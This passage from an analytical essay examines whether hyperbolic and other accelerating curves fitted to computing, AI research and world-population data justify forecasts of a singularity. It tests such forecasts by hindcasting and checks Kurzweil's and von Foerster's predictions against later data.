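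The growth law may also change partway. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that AI grows exponentially while humans are its engineers, and at a rate proportional to A² once it matches them and takes over. As an illustration, he lets processor performance double every 18 months and puts human intelligence at 100 times the present level of AI. AI then catches up after ten years and becomes infinite 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the starting gap moves the date by only five years, but the exponent matters much more. With A^1.1 in place of A² and the same growth rate at the takeover, AI would take 22 years after the takeover to become infinite, and with A·log A it would never do so. Growth in the first ten years is exponential in every version, so, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, we can't identify the later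 law from the current trend.

### The derivation from record-breaking

Nagy and colleagues derived their flexible curve, y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), from the timing of innovations in an appendix to their 2011 study, without assuming that better computers speed up research.

They treat the date of an innovation as random and write F(t) for the probability that it has arrived by date t. They assume that unit cost, 1/y, depends on the date only through F, never rises as F rises, and is never negative. They also assume that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm turns products into sums, so the cost must be proportional to −log F(t). The cost starts high, when the innovation would be surprisingly early, and falls to zero as F approaches 1.

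Next, they suppose that an innovation has many separate requirements and arrives when the last one is complete, so its date is the latest of many random dates. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that if the requirements are nearly independent, the latest date usually has approximately one of three distributions. Putting these distributions into y = −1/log F gives the flexible curve. The table shows a simple example of each.

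| When each requirement is met | Distribution of the last date | Curve for y |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time up to a deadline T, and certain by then | Reversed Weibull, λ = −1 | 1/(T − t) |
| The same chance every year, with no deadline | Gumbel, λ = 0 | Exponential |
| A yearly chance that falls in proportion to the time already waited | Fréchet, λ above 0 | Power of t |

If innovations arrive as this derivation supposes, the singular date is the deadline by which every requirement is certain to be met. With a deadline of 2050, for example, the probability F reaches 1 in 2050, the cost reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. The derivation assumes this deadline without explaining why technical problems should share one. Nagy and colleagues infer it from their negative estimates of λ, which came from fitting the curve.

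The same mechanism can also produce the curves that stay finite. Once most requirements are met, y is roughly inversely proportional to the probability that any given requirement is still unmet. The growth rate of y therefore equals the chance per year of meeting an unmet requirement. If that chance rises by a fixed amount each year, y follows e^(t²). If it rises by a fixed percentage, y follows a double exponential. The theory doesn't specify how that chance changes, so it doesn't determine how the growth rate changes.

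Extreme-value theory leaves out these two curves because it approximates the distribution around the dates when the last requirement is likely to be met. Between F = 1% and F = 99%, y grows only about 460-fold, but Kurzweil's formula for speed per dollar rises by a factor of more than 100 trillion over the twentieth century. To cover that much growth, F must get extremely close to 1, where a tiny error in F can change y enormously. The approximation is therefore least reliable over most of the range the derivation covers.

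### Feedback that takes time

The models of Kurzweil, Solomonoff and Moravec all assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody first has to design the better chip, manufacture it and put it to use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this delay to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps.

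Suppose a quantity A gains f(A) in each round of feedback, and each round takes a year. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the first five years. This is roughly a double exponential, because A approximately squares at each step and its logarithm doubles. Under the continuous law dA/dt = A², A would become infinite after one year.

Ord shows that no choice of f can produce a singularity if the steps have a fixed length. Only finitely many steps fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the steps get shorter but never shorter than some minimum. For a singularity, two conditions must both hold:

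- The lengths of all the steps must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many steps fit before some date.
- The gains from all the steps must have an infinite sum, so that A passes every finite level.

Both conditions must hold, however easily one of them is met. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every step multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many steps fit into about 101 years, and a gain of only 1/n at the nth step is enough to produce a singularity. Half a year before the singular date, though, A would have risen by only about 530.

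Solomonoff's story passes both tests, since its steps take 2, 1, ½ years and so on, and each step doubles the speed. It works only if a research cycle can become arbitrarily short, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but preparing a better training run takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can take three months or more. They mention workarounds, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far these can go.

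If rounds of feedback have a minimum length, growth could accelerate for a while and then settle into a faster exponential. Suppose each round raises A by 50%, the first takes a year, and each takes 10% less time than the last until rounds take a month. If the rounds kept shrinking, their total length would approach ten years, so a hyperbolic curve fitted to the early data would have its singular date around year 10. But the rounds reach the one-month minimum after about nine years, when A is about 17,000 times its starting value. A then grows by 50% a month, reaching a little under a million times its starting value by year 10. This path resembles the two-piece exponential of the 2011 study, but with a gradual acceleration instead of a sharp break. Ord expects the fast exponential would eventually flatten too, as A approached some limit.

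The step-length theorem is a strong argument against a literal infinity, but it is little help in choosing a curve for past data, because the stepped curve stays close to the smooth one when the steps are short compared with the time left before the singular date. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A²/30 has its singular date in year 30, and it can be compared with the same law applied in yearly steps.

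| Year | Continuous | Yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 29 | 30 | 9.6 |
| 30 | Infinite | 12.6 |
| 36 | None | About 35,000 |

The curves differ by less than 10% for the first 20 years. A hyperbola could therefore fit data from those years very well, even though the process that produced the data can never reach infinity.

### Estimates of the returns to research

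Economists have tried to measure the strength of the feedback. They often start from a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. It is unrelated to the λ of the flexible curve. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

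The feedback enters when AI does the research. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computers, a fixed stock of computers C supplies research labour of CA. Substituting CA for L gives the power law dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not directly in AI's intelligence.

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Recent papers usually report the ratio λ/β and often call it r too. The ratio and the exponent both have a threshold of 1, but they are not interchangeable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. At a current growth rate of 10% a year, the singular date is 50 years away. Mistaking the ratio for the exponent would put it 20 years away.

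The ratio also measures how fast research gets harder. If λ is 1, a ratio of 1.2 means each doubling of efficiency takes 78% more research than the last, and a ratio of 1.9 means it takes 44% more. Both are below 100%, the increase at which Solomonoff's doubling times would stop shrinking.

These are the lowest and highest of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way. However, the uncertainty is large. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with ranges that include values above and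 below 1, and describes the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also notes that frequent measurements of software progress are rare.

The most recent estimates, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), divide AI's contribution into how much research a given amount of computing can do and how many research tasks AI can do at all. Even with unlimited AI labour, progress is eventually limited by how fast humans finish the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do more tasks but works no more efficiently, the same computers have to be spread over more work. Each part has its own returns ratio, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

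| Part of AI progress | Returns ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that sampled the uncertain inputs. Efficiency was the weaker part in 80% of the simulations, and published estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli defines an explosion as a growth rate that keeps rising as technology advances, and shows that in this model the same conditions make technology infinite in finite time. The two outcomes coincide because the model uses power laws throughout. The 49% therefore reflects uncertainty about the ratios, but not about whether a power law is the right form.

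The need for computing power could also change the threshold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu consider research that needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If labour can readily substitute for computing power, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β. If it can't, a fixed stock of computers limits useful research however much AI labour is available. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models.

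All these estimates concern AI software, and the feedback they describe occurs only if AI does much of the research. So they can't explain why doubling times shortened in the twentieth century, when people designed the computers and the number of researchers depended on budgets and training. For that period, Kurzweil's assumption that resources grew on their own may be more accurate than Sandberg's objection suggests, even if it fails later.

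Better estimates of the exponent r would still leave the singular date uncertain. Ord warns that such estimates cover only a limited range of A, and r can rise or fall as A grows. In Kendiukhov's model, for example, a researcher would measure exactly 1 until AI took over and 2 afterwards. Ord accepts a local estimate above 1 as some evidence for a singularity, but he also recommends tracking how the estimate changes as A grows and how much shorter the steps in the feedback can become. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially initial training and later reinforcement learning.

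## What a singular date can and cannot mean

No computer can be infinitely fast, so even a precise estimate of the singular date, T, would not be a forecast of infinite computing speed. Researchers disagree about whether this limit counts against the hyperbolic curve itself or only against extending it to T.

### The argument from impossible infinity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil objects to hyperbolic growth because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine "given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". The same objection applies to double exponential growth, because finite resources also rule out sufficiently large finite values, and a double exponential eventually exceeds any finite limit. So do e^(t²) and the plain exponential, only later. The historian Michael Bess raises the objection against Kurzweil himself in *Appendix L*, arguing that Kurzweil's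 own timetable of ever-faster progress soon becomes absurd.

Sandberg gives a geometric version of the limit on resources. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most as the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of such an expansion, the volume grows eightfold, while a quantity growing at 1% a year grows about 21,000-fold. If each unit of that quantity needs a fixed amount of matter or energy, even this slow exponential growth has to end.

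### Where the physical limits lie

Physics sets several limits on computing. Rolf Landauer derived the first limit in the table in 1961, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published the second in 1998, and the third, which Sandberg quotes, is Jacob Bekenstein's.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature | At least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules |
| Elementary operations per second for each joule in the computer | At most 6 × 10^33 |
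| Information in 1 kg of matter within a radius of 1 metre | At most about 10^43 bits |

Under the first limit, a one-kilowatt computer at room temperature can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second. Suppose $1,000 buys such a computer and each calculation erases one bit. Kurzweil's formula for speed per $1,000 then passes the limit in about 2043. If each calculation erases 100 bits, the formula passes the limit in about 2038. Engineers could get around this limit by running the computer colder or by using reversible circuits, which erase fewer bits.

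The second limit, the energy available in matter, is much harder to avoid. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter went into computing, it could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Kurzweil's formula reaches that speed for $1,000 in about 2090. If $1,000 still bought a kilogram of computer then, his curve would become physically impossible within a century of his writing, even though it stays finite.

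Storage has more room to grow. The third limit is about 10^22 times all the information people stored in 2007, and Sandberg considers such limits so loose that they rule out little besides infinite storage. Still, if the world's storage capacity kept growing exponentially at its 2000–2007 rate of 0.25 per year, it would reach the limit for an object with the mass and radius of the Earth around the year 2500.

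Economic limits may come first. Nagy and colleagues cite Steve Jurvetson's observation that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. If a factory costs a ten-thousandth of the world's yearly output, and output grows at 3% a year, these two exponential trends would make a factory cost a full year's output after about 46 years.

### Formulas that hold over a limited range

Sandberg answers the argument from infinity by saying that a growth model doesn't have to hold forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contain mathematical singularities, which physicists take as marking where the theories stop applying. He thinks we should judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, not by what it predicts for a date when something outside the model will probably have intervened. He gives the same answer to economists who ruled out growth laws that produce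 infinite knowledge in finite time.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares the hyperbola to the early part of an S-shaped curve. An exponential often describes the start of a process well, even though growth later levels off. He proposes adding a braking term to the growth law that is negligible at first and dominant near a ceiling:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K.

Suppose f(A) = A² and K = 10^12, so that growth stops when A reaches one million. At A = 1,000 the brake reduces growth by one part in a million, and at A = 100,000 by only 1%. If A starts at 1 and time is in years, the hyperbola without the brake reaches its singular date after one year and passes 100,000 about five minutes before then. Data from nearly the whole year would therefore fit the hyperbola without giving any information about the ceiling.

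This reply shows that the argument from infinity is not a reason to reject a hyperbolic fit to past data, but it gives no reason to prefer the hyperbola to a finite curve that fits equally well. It also makes T much less significant, because T lies outside the range where the formula applies. A researcher who defends the fit by saying that it will fail before T can't then treat T as the date of the predicted event.

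An infinite value is physically possible for some measures, such as Ord's example of the mean time between failures. Suppose a system's failure rate falls in a straight line, from 4 tasks in every 1,000 in year 0 to 2 in year 10 and none in year 20. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 250 to 500 in year 10 and becomes infinite in year 20. Perfect reliability may be unlikely, but it does not require infinite matter or energy.

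Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. The equations for a black hole seemed to become infinite at its outer boundary, the event horizon, until physicists found coordinates in which they didn't. Computing speed and storage density are different because neither can be infinite.

### T as the latest date for a change of regime

Nagy and colleagues write that if the hyperbolic form is correct, "a regime change is inevitable", because the trend has to break before T. Johansen and Sornette similarly describe singularities as idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". An advantage of this argument over calculations from physical limits is that it gives a latest date for the break even if no one knows which limit will cause it.

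The conclusion that the trend must break by T depends on the trend being hyperbolic. Log-quadratic and double exponential growth must also break at some point, but those curves give no latest date. Since the technology records don't clearly favor the hyperbola over the alternatives, they don't establish that a break must come by T.

Even when the hyperbola fits very well, the break can come long before T. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two millennia. They found an exponent of 0.990 ± 0.009 and a singular date of 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, and the typical error of the fit was about 7%. They took the exact day, 13 November, from von Foerster's birthday.

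That day has now passed. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula implied population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025. The actual population is a little over 8 billion, and many governments worry about low birth rates.

The date of the break depends on how one measures it. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, 57 years before the predicted singularity. But a historian quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) says the formula became inaccurate in about 1993. The two dates are compatible because population was above the formula's curve when the growth rate began to fall, and took over two decades to drop below it. Population reached 5 billion in 1987, when the formula gives 4.7 billion, and 6 billion in 1999, when the formula gives 6.8 billion.

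Johansen and Sornette estimated T as 2052 ± 10 years, but knew that growth had peaked about 80 years before that date. They attributed the early peak to the rounding-off that happens near singularities in real systems, and pointed out that 80 years is only 4% of the 2,000-year record. This fairly describes the shape of the curve, but it makes the forecast hard to test. If a slowdown 80 years early counts as the predicted change, the ± 10 years is little guide to when the change will happen.

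A limit on the growth rate gives a more useful date. If the growth rate, p/(T − t), can't exceed some maximum r per year, the curve must fail at least p/r years before T. With p = 1 and a maximum of 4% a year, for example, population had to leave the 1960 curve at least 25 years before its singular date, by about 2002. For a technology, the maximum might come from the time it takes to design and manufacture a new generation of machines.

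T also contains no information about what causes the break or what follows it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes the value of a singular date as practically unrelated to the constraints that slow growth. Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a similar change, with a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant the date as a tongue-in-cheek argument for acting before finite resources imposed a limit.

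Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, drew the stronger conclusion that the present era will end irreversibly. They added that no innovation of the familiar kind can prevent this, because innovation helps bring about the singularity. Their fits can't support this conclusion, because the equation describes growth before the change of regime and so can't show whether the change will be reversible.

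### When each curve reaches a finite level

Most practical questions are about a finite threshold, such as the speed needed for a particular task or the point at which a physical limit stops progress. The next table gives the year in which each of the three earlier curves, matched at year 0, reaches a given multiple of its year-0 level. It also includes an exponential that keeps growing at their year-0 rate, 0.25.

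| Multiple | Hyperbolic (T = year 100) | Double exponential | Log-quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 46 |
| 10^10 | 60 | 65 | 69 | 92 |
| 10^20 | 84 | 104 | 116 | 184 |
| 10^40 | 97 | 154 | 189 | 368 |

All three accelerating curves reach 10^20 within 32 years of one another, although only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity. The exponential takes another 68 years. The date at which a curve reaches a threshold like this depends more on whether growth accelerates than on whether the curve has a singularity. An error in the threshold has an even smaller effect. Raising it a hundredfold, to 10^22, delays the hyperbolic curve by 3 years, the log-quadratic curve by 8 and the exponential by 18.

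The gap between the exponential and the other curves depends on where the exponential starts. Suppose the record follows the log-quadratic curve until year 30 and then keeps growing at the rate reached that year, 0.325. The quantity then reaches 10^20 in about year 145, which is 29 years after the log-quadratic curve does, instead of 68. A forecaster who ignores the acceleration therefore makes a smaller error by extrapolating a recent growth rate than by fitting a single exponential to the whole record.

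A simple rule shows when the choice among accelerating curves starts to matter. Let x be the time that the exponential needs to reach the threshold, divided by the time left until T. As multiples of the time left until T, the four waiting times are:

- exponential: x
- log-quadratic: √(1 + 2x) − 1
- double exponential: log(1 + x)
- hyperbolic: 1 − e^(−x)

When x is 0.1, the three accelerating curves agree to within 0.3%, and the exponential takes about 5% longer. When x is 1.84, as it is for 10^20 in the example, the log-quadratic curve takes 38% longer than the hyperbolic one. As x grows further, the hyperbolic date approaches T while the others keep moving later.

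The choice of formula can therefore change the date by centuries when the hyperbola reaches the threshold only very near T. How close to T this happens depends on the exponent p, because x is the natural logarithm of the required multiple divided by p. In the example, p is 25, which spreads the growth over decades, and the hyperbola passes 10^20 sixteen years before T. If p were 1, with a growth rate of 1% in year 0 and T still in year 100, the hyperbola would pass 10^20 about 30 trillionths of a second before T. A double exponential with the same starting growth rate and acceleration would reach it in year 385, and a log-quadratic curve in year 865.

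The choice of formula also matters more when the threshold is a growth rate instead of a level. Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as crossing a boundary after which growth increases sharply, so nothing has to become infinite. If the boundary in the example is a doubling time of one year, the hyperbolic curve crosses it in year 64, the double exponential in year 102 and the log-quadratic curve in year 177, while the exponential never does. The accelerating curves' crossing dates span 113 years, compared with 32 years for the 10^20 level.

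## Checking the curves against later data

Some forecasts from these curves are now old enough to check. Kurzweil published his formula for speed per dollar in 2005, and the singular date of the 1960 population curve passed in November 2026. Researchers can also test a curve without waiting decades by fitting it to the earlier part of a record and measuring how well it predicts the later part.

### Hindcasting

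Hindcasting means fitting a curve to the data before a cut-off date and testing its predictions against the later data. Repeating the test with other cut-off dates shows how the errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. The test is fair only if the formula was chosen without using the later data. Kurzweil chose a double exponential after seeing the whole twentieth century, so a hindcast that fits it to 1900–1960 and predicts 2000 would overstate how well the formula forecasts.

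In 2013, Nagy and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on cost and production data for 62 technologies. MIT News reports that these ranged from beer and aluminum to computers and aircraft, each with at least a decade of consistent data. The best of the six laws they tested was Theodore Wright's, from 1936, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production rises by a fixed percentage. Moore's law, generalized to an exponential fall in cost over time, did almost as well.

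Wright's law and Moore's law often make the same forecast. Suppose that, under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%. If cumulative production doubles every three years, cost falls by 20% every three years, which is an exponential fall over time, as in Moore's law. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If production doubled faster and faster, Wright's law would give a super-exponential fall in cost, but cost would reach zero at a finite date only if cumulative production became infinite then. None of the six laws was a hyperbola or a double exponential in time, so the study did not test the curves the same group had fitted in 2011.

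*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law, and that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two laws is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Other hindcasts have had mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the data for 2014–2018 fell inside their prediction intervals, but four years is a short test and wide intervals are easy to satisfy. The review also covers a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts and data-driven models for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs fell.

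A forecast can miss by a lot without its formula being wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady trend, and used 53 technologies to test how its forecast errors spread over time. In the simplest version, each year's change is the trend plus an independent shock with standard deviation σ. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks h years ahead has an error with variance

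σ²(h + h²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. With σ = 0.2 and 20 years of data, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 2.2 after ten years and 5.7 after thirty. Farmer and Lafond's version allows successive shocks to be correlated, which widens the errors further if the correlation is positive.

These errors are large compared with the differences between the curves. In the earlier example of three curves matched at year 0, the hyperbolic curve is 1.34 times as high as the log-quadratic one after 30 years, and the log-quadratic curve is 3.1 times as high as the exponential. If the errors behaved like this random walk, a single 30-year hindcast could not reliably distinguish even the exponential from the others. Farmer and Lafond got more information from their data by rescaling the errors of many technologies so that they could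 pool them.

### Kurzweil's curve and the chips of 2023

Kurzweil's formula is precise enough to test directly. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* estimates the human brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second and uses the formula to predict that $1,000 will buy that much computing around 2023. The formula also predicts that the same capacity will cost one cent by around 2037, and that $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the whole human race, by around 2049. The test concerns only computing speed per dollar, so it doesn't depend on whether 10^16 is a good estimate for a brain.

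For 2023 the formula gives 1.1 × 10^16. The next table compares that with three chips on sale that year.

| Chip and price | Type of calculation | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula | Year the formula reaches this speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, $270 | 32-bit, general | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135-fold | 2016 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 32-bit, general | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210-fold | 2016 |
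| Nvidia H100, about $30,600 | 8-bit, matrix | 6.5 × 10^13 | 170-fold | 2016 |
| Nvidia H100, about $30,600 | 8-bit, matrix, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10^14 | 83-fold | 2017 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit, matrix | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26-fold | 2019 |

The 8-bit speeds apply only to multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. The fourth row also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The 32-bit rows are the closest match to Kurzweil's series because his older machines did general arithmetic, and in those rows the formula was more than 100 times too high. The prices cover only the chip or card, not the rest of the computer, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it was. Converting the prices to 2005 dollars would reduce the shortfall by raising each speed by a little over half.

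This miss is easy to overlook on a plot of the whole record, because the formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023 and a hundredfold shortfall takes up only about a tenth of the height. The miss amounts to a delay of about seven years on the 32-bit measure and about four years on the most favorable 8-bit measure.

An end to acceleration alone can't explain the shortfall. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.57 per year in 2000. If speed per dollar had followed the formula until then and kept growing at that rate, $1,000 would have bought 1.4 × 10^15 calculations per second in 2023, 17 times the best 32-bit figure. The actual average growth rate from 2000 to 2023 was about 0.45 with 32-bit arithmetic, or 0.52 with a switch to 8-bit arithmetic at the end. Adjusting for inflation adds roughly 0.02 to each.

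At a growth rate of 0.45 per year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2034, 11 years later than Kurzweil predicted. It would buy 10^26 in about 2085, 36 years later than he predicted.

Nordhaus saw signs of a slowdown in his own series, which ended in 2014. He thought chip speeds might have grown more slowly over the last decade, but that parallel computing, cloud computing and better software had made up for this in many applications. He reported that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 ran at 9.3 × 10^16 operations a second, and that supercomputer speeds had grown by 82% a year over the previous nine years. He expected a speed of 10^18 by 2017, but this looks like a slip, since growth of 82% a year would take until 2020 to reach that speed. The Frontier supercomputer reached it in 2022, after growth of about 50% a year, so even a plain exponential fitted to those nine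 years overestimated later growth.

### Speed per dollar from 2023 to 2030

A 2023 comparison estimated that speed per dollar would improve about 1,000-fold by 2030 if the long accelerating trend continued, and tenfold if a recent exponential trend did. Over those seven years, tenfold growth means a doubling every 2.1 years, and 1,000-fold growth means one every eight and a half months. The 1,000-fold figure is also higher than Kurzweil's formula gives, which is about 260-fold over the same period.

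To return to the formula's level, speed per dollar would have to rise much more than that, about 7,000-fold from the best 8-bit figure in the table or 35,000-fold from the best 32-bit one. The 1,000-fold forecast therefore matches neither a continuation of Kurzweil's growth rates nor a return to his curve. The tenfold forecast is closer to the actual improvement in chips since then.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the successor to the RTX 4090, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999. It performs about 4.2 × 10^14 8-bit matrix calculations per second per $1,000, almost exactly the same as the older card. Over the 27 months between the two launches, this figure should have doubled under the tenfold forecast and risen ninefold under the 1,000-fold forecast. The newer card can also do 4-bit floating-point arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed, so a series that always used the lowest available precision would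 show a doubling.

Two gaming cards from one company are too little evidence to predict what will happen by 2030, but Kurzweil's formula gives a value for 2026 that is far above the RTX 5090's at any plausible precision. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^17, about 260 times the card's 8-bit figure at its launch price and 130 times its 4-bit figure.

### Storage and memory since 2010

Later data can show whether doubling times kept shrinking, but the 2011 study's singularity dates for storage were too uncertain for fifteen more years of data to confirm or refute.

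For hard disks, the doubling time rose from a little over two years to about four. A standard 3.5-inch drive has a fixed size, so its capacity tracks storage per unit of volume. The largest such drive held 1 terabyte in 2007, 3 terabytes in 2010 and 36 terabytes in early 2025, a 12-fold increase since 2010. A forecaster in 2010 who started from a two-year doubling time would have predicted 140-fold growth over that period with a plain exponential, and about 900-fold with the 2011 study's flexible curve at λ = −0.1.

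The decline in disk prices slowed as well. A gigabyte of hard disk storage cost roughly 5 to 10 cents in 2010 and about 1.5 cents in the early 2020s, so storage per dollar doubled only every four to seven years.

Flash memory did better on density. The largest microSD card held 32 gigabytes in 2010 and 1 terabyte in 2019, a doubling every 1.8 years. Because these cards were already much denser than hard disks in 2010, a record series for density would follow flash and show little slowdown up to 2019. A record series for cost would have to use disks or tape, because flash costs more per gigabyte. Whether storage kept up its earlier pace therefore depends on whether a forecaster had chosen density or cost.

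The price of computer memory rose steeply from late 2025, as AI data centers took a growing share of supply. A series of record highs in memory per dollar would show this only as a pause, because it can't fall.

### The population forecast for 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot supported their 1960 forecast with a kind of hindcast, estimating how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the singular date from the evidence available at the time. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the accuracy of their own forecast at about ten years. Most of this improvement came from being closer to the date, since each error is between about 13% and 26% of the time then remaining.

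Newer data make forecasts from these curves look less reliable. Yakovenko fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 with a curve that starts as an exponential and turns into a hyperbola, and got a singular date of 3130. Around the start of the Industrial Revolution, growth switched to a faster hyperbola with a singular date of 2030, so a forecaster using the earlier curve in 1700 would have put the singularity about 1,100 years later than the newer fit does. The date also depends on the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

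Demographers immediately objected to the 1960 paper, arguing that population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts a report from the journal *Science*. They were right, but the formula's doubling time didn't fall to nine months until mid-2025. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the singular date.

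Signs that the formula was failing appeared much earlier in the growth rate. The rate peaked in 1970, still above the 1.7% a year that the formula implied, but fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. By 1987 the formula implied 2.5% a year, while the actual rate was under 2%.

Once population fell below the curve, the gap widened quickly.

| Middle of the year | 1960 formula | Actual or estimated population | Formula divided by actual |
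|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion | 7 |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.23 billion | 16 |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.30 billion | 58 |

The 2023 figure is the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses. The last two come from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) also gives a population of around 8.3 billion.

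### A second forecast from the same hyperbola

Yakovenko did not discard the hyperbola when population left it. He replaced it with a curve that follows it closely until a few decades before the singular date and then rounds off:

N(t) = C/√((T − t)² + τ²).

Here N is population, T is still the hyperbola's singular date, and τ sets how early the rounding begins. When T − t is much larger than τ, the formula is almost exactly C/(T − t). At T the population reaches a maximum of C/τ instead of infinity, then falls as steeply as it rose. With T = 2030 and τ = 32 years, a slightly more detailed version of this curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well and peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030.

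That forecast already looks doubtful. The population estimate for mid-2026 is above the maximum predicted for 2030. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations' ones, but this probably explains only part of the difference. The growth rates differ more, with the rounded curve implying about 0.3% in 2026 and Statistics Times giving 0.83%. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two after 2030, and considers such a delay tiny on the scale of human history.

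Yakovenko's curve peaks in 2030 because of how he rounded off the hyperbola. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had instead rounded off the curve for the number of people added each year, which gives a population that levels off and never falls. Both population curves approach the same hyperbola in the distant past, so nobody could have used population data from before the slowdown to tell which was right. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it requires the yearly additions to peak at the singular date, and they peaked decades before 2030. His own version now has a similar timing problem.

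### What a missed forecast refutes

The 1960 forecast combined a description of the past with an assumption that the same growth law would continue. The assumption failed, but the curve still fits the population estimates from before 1958 as closely as it did in 1960, regardless of what happened after 1970. Yakovenko found two growth regimes where von Foerster's group found one, which does count against the earlier fit, but that evidence comes from better data about the past.

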